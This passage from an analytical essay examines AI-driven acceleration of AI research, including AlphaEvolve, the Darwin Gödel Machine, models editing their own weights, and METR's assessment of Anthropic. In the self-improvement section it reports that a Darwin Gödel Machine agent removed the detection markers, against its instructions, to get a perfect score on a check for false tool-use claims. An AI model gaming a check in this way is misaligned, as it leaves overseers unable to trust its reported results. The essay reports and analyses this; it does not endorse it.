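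This helps explain why experiments use so much compute. In the example, a researcher who compared the two methods only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would see no reason to switch. To find the advantage, the researcher would have to train models of several sizes with each method, compare the slopes, and then do larger runs to check that the trend continues. The inventors of the transformer could see its advantage with 64 processors, but they could not have measured how large it would be in a model like Grok 4, which took about 20 million times as much compute as their largest model.

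Forecasts of effective compute, including those that imply reaching the evolution anchor sooner, usually multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. If much of the algorithmic gain appears only at larger scale, a chip shortage would slow growth in efficiency as well as in compute.

The result has limits. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments, their total falls short of the earlier estimate, and they studied text prediction up to 2023. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since.

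### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how much compute they used to train their leading 2026 models. Outsiders know roughly how many processors OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, but they can't calculate the total compute without knowing how long and how efficiently the processors ran.

Anthropic's S-1 can be used to set a rough upper limit on the compute that went into any one model in the first half of 2026. Suppose a processor costs $2 an hour and carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for widely used hardware. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the estimated $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in those six months would buy about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or eight times Grok 4's training run. Unless the research share was much larger than that estimate or Anthropic paid far less for compute, no single model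 can have used more than this in that period, and the largest one probably used much less.

At the same price, all $900.9 billion of the contracts would buy about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is about 60 times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor but about 1/5,000 of what the genome anchor requires. This compares only sizes, because compute will almost certainly get cheaper before 2045 and Anthropic will use most of it for things other than a single training run.

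Developers are even more secretive about their methods. Outsiders mostly don't know which kinds of data and reward the companies use, how many experiments fail, or whether a new model is better because of a larger training run or a new idea. DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 is still one of the few detailed ones. People who say the latest models vindicate scaling, or new ideas, are therefore usually guessing about why those models improved.

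Budgets also reflect competition. Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and his company kept signing contracts for more compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless its rivals do. Such a company may keep spending even if its managers have serious doubts, because being wrong about scaling hurts each company less if its rivals are wrong too. So large budgets are evidence of what managers are afraid to miss, but much weaker evidence that scaling will produce AGI, since many people can make the same mistake.

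### A business plan that includes self-improvement

Anthropic expects its own models to do part of its future research. Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. This is his summary, not Anthropic's wording. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that it needs automated research to stay in business.

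In an amended version of the filing, Anthropic said its future models may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also acknowledged that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately in the past, and might not in the future.

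The prospectus lists several ways this could go wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that applies even if people do all the research, which is that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

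Lawyers include such lists of risks partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, and saying that something "may" happen commits the company to very little. Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, but its length is weak evidence of how likely any of the risks are. Anthropic's admission that it has been slow to notice acceleration is more informative, because it concerns something that has already happened and gives investors a reason to doubt the company's monitoring.

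Anthropic also said it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. It didn't say that Claude would be unable to do the work. Human developers have built models without fully understanding them, and Claude might too, but people would then find it hard to know whether the new models were safe. Anthropic is considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to keep people in control of the process. But if Mowshowitz has read the plan correctly, the company also has a strong commercial reason to automate the work before anyone understands it.

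## AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and weight editing: how an opaque system can improve itself

Anthropic hopes that Claude will do AI research much as people do, by writing code and running experiments. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more direct approach, a "seed AI" program that could read and rewrite its own design. It might start out much less intelligent than a human. It would find a weak part of its design, replace it with a better one, and then use its improved abilities to look for the next. This would require understanding what each part was for, so the first version would need to be well organised and readable.

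A large neural network's abilities depend on billions of weights that nobody can explain, and the network has no special insight into them. Claude, for example, gave a false account of how it adds numbers. Some people therefore doubt that scaling could lead to recursive self-improvement. If a system has to understand its own design to improve it, an opaque system can't improve itself, and making it larger only adds to what it would have to understand.

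This objection overlooks every part of the design except the weights. A model's performance also depends on the program that trained it, the chips that ran that program, and the software that gives the model tools and memory. People wrote or designed all of these in languages that a model can read. Evolution improved brains by trial and error alone, so the objection is also wrong to assume that improving a system requires understanding it.

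Researchers have used AI systems to improve the code and chips used in training, and the program around a model whose weights stay fixed. In two experiments from November 2026, researchers also used AI systems to improve the weights.

### Improving the code and chips used in training

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It uses language models to improve computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a test that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

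1. It takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes a change to the code.
3. The test runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

AlphaEvolve's method resembles natural selection, except that a language model proposes the mutations, which makes far fewer of them useless. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker language model, needed millions of proposals to make a discovery, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands.

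Google reported several savings from AlphaEvolve. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's chips. This made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a chip design, though Google's standard design software independently found the same saving.

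AlphaEvolve used Gemini models, so Gemini had helped make its own successors cheaper to train. One percent of a training run the size of Grok 4's is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, worth roughly $7 million at the price assumed earlier. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent. The 23 percent speed-up saved so little overall because the code it applied to must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months.

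Nobody had to understand Gemini's weights for any of this. The new scheduling rule was a few lines of ordinary code, and Google's engineers valued it partly because they could read and debug it. An opaque system can therefore produce improvements that people can check, even if they can't check the system that proposed them.

AlphaEvolve depends on a good automatic test. A computer can quickly check whether a multiplication is correct and measure how long it took. But testing a new network architecture means training models with it, sometimes at large scale, so the changes that could matter most also take the most computation to test.

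### Rewriting the program around a fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in May 2025, improves a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model and a program that gives it instructions, lets it open and edit files, and decides what happens after each step. The agent rewrites this program but doesn't change the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues named their system after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so they used tests instead.

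The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent then changes its own code, and the system tests the result on programming tasks. Any descendant that can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor agent sometimes has a much better descendant.

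After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made up of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent gained features that a human programmer might add, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or generating several solutions and choosing the best. Some of these features also helped when the researchers switched the program to a different language model.

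These are large gains, but the starting agent was crude. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best human-designed open-source agents, so the system mostly caught up with human engineering. A better program can bring out abilities that a model already has, much as a better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But improving the program probably can't keep producing gains indefinitely while the model stays the same. The rules for choosing parents and scoring descendants also stayed fixed, so the system didn't rewrite everything that determined its progress.

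One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly because the system had to test many agents. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

In a separate experiment, the system also found a way to cheat. The researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they detected these claims with special markers in the agents' output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Decades earlier, a rule in Lenat's EURISKO had similarly got itself credited with other rules' discoveries. People could see what the newer system had done because the change was in readable code.

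### Changing the weights directly

Editing weights comes closest to what Yudkowsky imagined, and the opacity objection should apply to it most strongly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the difficulty by having a model write its own training data and choose some of the training settings. Ordinary gradient descent then changed the weights, so the model didn't need to know what any weight did.

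Two groups have since tried changing weights without training. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described giving GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of a much smaller model that often got stuck repeating itself. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights and raised the model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. But Astra could not improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. This suggests that Astra had repaired a specific fault in the first model, which was far weaker than Astra.

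Two weeks later, the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, had edited its own weights. The model received mathematics problems it had already attempted, along with its graded answers. It could run Python code to inspect and change a copy of its weights, read its own internal activity, and have the original and edited versions answer the same problems. The software blocked gradients and optimisers. It also rejected edits that only rescaled a whole grid of weights, since these could act like a change in how randomly the model picks words.

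The model's main problem was that it didn't stop. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about 80 percent of its answers were cut off, but 96 percent of those it finished were correct. With a limit of 16,384, it sometimes found the right answer and then repeated a sentence until it reached the limit, in one case 549 times.

In one session the model compared its average internal activity on 20 answers that finished with its activity on 20 that didn't. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, *u*, in the long list of numbers that each layer updates. The model then weakened what layer 8 writes along that direction:

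new *W* = *W* − 0.05 × *u* × *u*ᵀ × *W*

Here *W* is the grid of weights that produces the layer's output, and *u* has length 1. If the output were just two numbers, 10 and 3, and *u* pointed along the first, the edit would change the output to 9.5 and 3. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent, a gain that barely passed the researchers' test for statistical significance.

Fan and colleagues then added a check. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tried it on 256 problems that the model couldn't see, and the model decided from the result whether to go ahead. In five of eight sessions it submitted nothing. The other three gave these results, compared with 57.2 percent for the unedited model:

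| Session | Edit | Gain in the check (points) | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added 3 to a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed and amplified one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Added 0.5 to the timing setting in 48 layers | 2.5 | 63.8% |

The last two gains are far too large to be due to chance, and the researchers had set the final test in advance. The model answered each of the 490 problems eight times and had not seen any of them while editing its weights. This is good evidence that the model can sometimes make a useful change to its own weights.

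It is much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement. Fan and colleagues say that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but every session began with the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. If the three edits came in random order, they had a one-in-six chance of running from worst to best. The most important experiment would be to have an edited model edit itself again, which the researchers leave to future work.

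The check also didn't distinguish the best edit from the worst. Both gained 2.5 points on it, but on new problems the best gained 6.6 points and the worst only 0.5, which could be chance. Only the larger test showed which edit to keep. That test allowed up to 64 million tokens of answers for each edit, about six times as many as the model could generate in all its own experiments during a session. Each session took only a few hours on one graphics processor, so finding an edit took little computation, but measuring it reliably took more.

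The best edit also required little understanding of how the model does mathematics. It added the same number in all 48 layers to the timing setting, which affects how quickly some layers lose information about earlier text. People could find such a simple adjustment by trying a few values. The edit probably helped mostly by letting the model finish more answers, so it doesn't show that the model became better at reasoning.

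In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the model could find a fault they had planted. They overwrote eight rows of weights in one layer of a copy of the model with strong random noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical one in the same grid. It capped the extreme values in that grid and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 percent, while the original scored 58.5 percent. The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text.

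If the model had changed only the damaged grid, accuracy would have reached 55.0 percent. It found the fault but failed to detect that its other 19 changes were lowering accuracy. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because the researchers had used stronger noise after weaker noise barely affected the model's answers.

Smaller models from the same family did worse at both tasks. The one with 2 billion weights made no edits, while those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and stopped working properly. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, which may be true, but they report only one full session per task for each smaller model. When the largest model edited itself under the same token limit as the others, it also failed to find an improvement, though it detected this and withdrew its edit.

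The Rio Times, in an article by its automated newsroom, reported on 26 November that it had found no independent replication. The article also notes that Turing discussed machines altering their own instructions in a 1947 lecture. Fan and colleagues quote the lecture at the start of their preprint but leave out the end of the quoted sentence, "but this of course does not get us very far."

### What each route needs

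| What changes | Needs to understand the model's mechanism? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and chips (AlphaEvolve) | No | Thousands of proposals, with a test for each |
| Program around the model (Darwin Gödel Machine) | No | About two weeks and $22,000 for one run |
| Weights, by direct editing (Fan and colleagues) | A little, for some edits | A few hours on one processor, plus a much larger final test |

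The opacity objection therefore applies only to direct weight editing, and even there it is too strong. The 27-billion-weight model had only rough information about which internal activity went with unfinished answers, and that was sometimes enough for a useful edit. Interpretability research could make such edits more useful. But recursive self-improvement doesn't depend on that research, because AI systems can improve everything else that goes into a model and let training produce the new weights.

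All three routes need a score that measures the right thing. If the score is accurate and easy to compute, an AI system can try thousands of ideas without knowing why the good ones work. If it is noisy, the system may keep useless changes, and if it is easy to cheat, the system may learn to cheat. An opaque system has to test a change to find out what it does, whereas a seed AI that understood its own design could in principle work that out before making the change.

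### A simpler method that nobody has found

All these improvements are to existing methods. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that there is a much simpler and more powerful way of learning that nobody has discovered yet. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence at any scale, and thinks developers are making up for what these models lack with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

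Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning system with about 100 million similar units, which starts out knowing very little. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and human brains had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same basic brain learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly compact learning method can produce general intelligence, and that nobody yet knows what that method is.

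He guesses that a developer who knew the method could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. For a model like Chinchilla, a thousandth is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost under $1,000 at the price used above. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than 30 person-years of research. A thousand AI systems that could each do a researcher's work would finish 30 person-years of research in 11 days if they could divide it perfectly.

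Progress could then become sudden even if it had been gradual before, because developers would already own enough processors to run enormous numbers of copies of the new system. Byrnes thinks this could happen without any recursive self-improvement. Opaque systems might still help developers make the discovery sooner by proposing and testing new learning methods. At under $1,000 a trial, Anthropic's estimated spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would pay for almost 7 million trials.

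Byrnes doubts that language models would make the discovery. He expects them to be useful research tools, as programming libraries and search engines already are. But if experiments take as few resources as he thinks, AI systems could automate the search, provided that a partly correct method scores better than a wrong one. Byrnes says that existing theories of the cortex have produced only unimpressive toy models. If a method shows no sign of its power until every part is right, scores can't guide the search, and someone may need a theory first.

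The cortex shows that better learning methods are possible, since people learn from far less data than language models do. It is weaker evidence that such a method is easy to write down or needs little computing power. Even a method with a short description can be very hard to find, and evolution had an enormous amount of time to produce this one. The estimates of one graphics card and 30 person-years depend on Byrnes's views about how the brain computes, which other researchers dispute.

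### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who coined the term "prosaic AGI", is the best-known defender of the opposite view. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at AI research, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. Developers will use the weaker system as soon as it is worth using, so AI research will already be faster when the stronger one arrives. Google's use of AlphaEvolve fits this description well.

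He would also expect somebody to have found a far better method already if one existed, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and points out that a mathematical proof can be short and still take generations to find. His examples show that such delays can happen, but not that one is likely in a field where thousands of well-paid researchers are looking.

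*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives some further support to the gradual view. It says that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small improvements. Around 110 separate savings of 1 percent would add up to a threefold gain, so a system like AlphaEvolve could contribute a great deal without making a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to slow any self-reinforcing growth eventually, so that it follows an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when this would happen. They list a paradigm shift as one possible route to superintelligence, so they don't rule out what Byrnes describes.

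The history of algorithms gives less support to the gradual view if Gundlach and colleagues are right about how much the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed. But even transformers took years to have their full effect, because developers first had to build larger computers. They now have those computers, so a comparable discovery today could take effect much faster.

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine can't settle this dispute, because Byrnes also expects language models to improve gradually until a different kind of system overtakes them. Better evidence for his view would be a small system that learned far more than a transformer from the same data and compute, and whose lead grew as researchers made the system larger. If he is right that little work would remain after that, developers would have very little time to respond.

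## Anthropic in 2026: how much AI speeds up AI research

Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole company's research is much harder than counting Google's individual savings from AlphaEvolve. In the most thorough attempt so far, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of the report. The most detailed economic model suggests that such a speed-up couldn't yet sustain itself.

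### What Anthropic had already said

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. It also reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it.

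None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much eight times as much code would increase a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found a more than twofold gain under every standard economic model he tried. The gain is well below eightfold because research also depends on work other than coding. For example, if output grows with the square root of code and the square root of everything else researchers do, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is wordier or less useful, the gain is smaller. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with him.

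Asking people how much AI helps them is even less reliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster, although they had taken 19 percent longer with it. Respondents to a 2026 METR survey estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic seemed to be claiming a fourfold gain from its Mythos model without explaining what it had measured or how carefully.

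In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the overall speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's later system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, gave a factor of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

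METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May it reviewed the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly worded staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

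### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work done between 12 August and 29 October by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

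The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score, including benchmarks that only some models have taken. It fits a curve of this kind:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent on it. The fitting program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best match all the known scores.

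METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

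The formula helps explain this sensitivity. With *s* set to 1, raising *C* by one unit can take a model from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark. If the model already scores 98.2 percent, the same increase takes it only to 99.3. A few wrongly marked questions could hide a gain that small or create a false one. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, so the answer depends increasingly on the shape of the curve.

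METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the data from the released models, but several later models also fall on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

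Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the Anthropic-only estimate more reliable. The first explanation would weaken the headline figure more. If the recent rate was the same in both calculations, the earlier rate for all developers was about 1.36 times Anthropic's (1.9 ÷ 1.4), and part of the acceleration would be Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

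Most of the METR team concluded from this, and from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, as Ajeya Cotra explains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed it. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. She may be right, but METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 was possibly an unusually slow period for Anthropic, and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section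 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing and presumably kept improving its models, but the growth in compute did not speed up.

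METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The interviews gave evidence of both kinds of cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much was due to AI. They told METR that AI mostly assists people and can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

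Outsiders have little evidence to check the 80 percent figure against. For example, even if more training compute is ruled out as the cause of faster progress, Anthropic could have given its researchers much more compute for experiments. Progress could then have sped up without AI becoming any more helpful. METR saw internal figures that bear on this, but the public can't see how it weighed them.

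Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

1. Progress comes from both compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If output grows with the square root of each, tripling it with no extra compute takes nine times as much work.
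3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps rising.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of 4 to 9 times at the start and perhaps 10 times today, allowing for AI causing only part of the acceleration. She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

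The match is weaker evidence than it looks. People voted in the polls with emoji, and METR gave the results very little weight. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much compute went into experiments. If experiment compute had been three times its old trend, researchers would have needed to become only three times as productive to triple the rate of algorithmic progress.

### What the public can't check

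METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR could say only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's conclusions depended on it. The conclusions did depend on the removed material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

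Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for speeding up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The second reason is serious if rapid progress is dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would remove the same information, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

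METR disclosed other facts that bear on how far to trust it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

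METR's conclusion is therefore best treated as expert judgment, which deserves less weight than a measurement others could repeat. Two evaluators with the same data might well have chosen different figures within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The conclusion still deserves more weight than Anthropic's statements about itself, because METR chose its own methods and was willing to say publicly that the August report had understated the acceleration.

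### When a speed-up sustains itself

Doubling the speed of research could be a one-off gain, like buying faster computers, but Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one arrive sooner. Economists study this by modeling how much research each improvement takes.

The central number is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure software efficiency, also called algorithmic efficiency, doubled about 9.5 times. That puts *r* at about 1.2 if the field's cumulative research effort doubled eight times over the same period, or about 0.7 if it doubled thirteen or fourteen times. Nobody has a good count of that effort, which is one reason estimates of *r* vary so much.

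Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of processors, and that they lose nothing by working in parallel. When software efficiency doubles, the same processors can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more effort than the last. The two effects combine as follows:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

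If the first doubling takes 6 months, the formula gives:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | about 3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | about 27 years |

When AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion. At *r* = 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 55 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point as the software approached whatever limit exists.

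Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. The second doubling in the table would take 17 months at the bottom of that range and less than 4 months at the top. The evidence is too weak to say which end is more likely, and a value for chess or image recognition may not apply to language models.

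### An estimate for today's systems

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the simple model can't say whether today's speed-up sustains itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, give a more general condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. It has to satisfy:

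*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. *a* is the effect of software efficiency on how fast new improvements are found, *b* is the effect of AI ability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of software efficiency on AI ability. In industries from farming to computer chips, *a* is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product *b* × *c* is the feedback through AI, in which more efficient software makes AI more able and so changes the rate of improvement.

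The simple model is the special case in which AI does all the research with no loss from working in parallel, so *b* × *c* is 1 and *a* is 1 − 1/*r*. An *r* of 1.2 gives 0.17 + 1, which passes the test, while an *r* of 0.7 gives −0.43 + 1, which fails.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated that, for current systems, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual gain at around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9 percent per point, compared with fourfold at 15 percent. But they also found that the gain per point had been rising, and they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

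This doesn't contradict METR's finding that progress was faster in a year when Anthropic was quickly adding staff and compute. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, who also works at METR, and his colleagues ask what would happen if those additions stopped. Progress could be twice as fast as before and still slow down as soon as the company stopped growing.

Cotra argues that this could change quickly, since a simple extrapolation, in which each gain in ability speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation needs the condition above to hold, and the best available estimate is that it did not hold in September. More careful evidence of the kind in the Slack polls could change that estimate. If research productivity rises by 15 percent with each point on the index, it doubles every 5 points, while at 9 percent it doubles every 8. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling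 between Mythos 5 and the best model of October. A careful version of that survey, together with the two models' index scores, would help show which rate is closer to the truth.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw estimates of efficiency growth at Anthropic but had to leave them out.

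### Waiting for experiments

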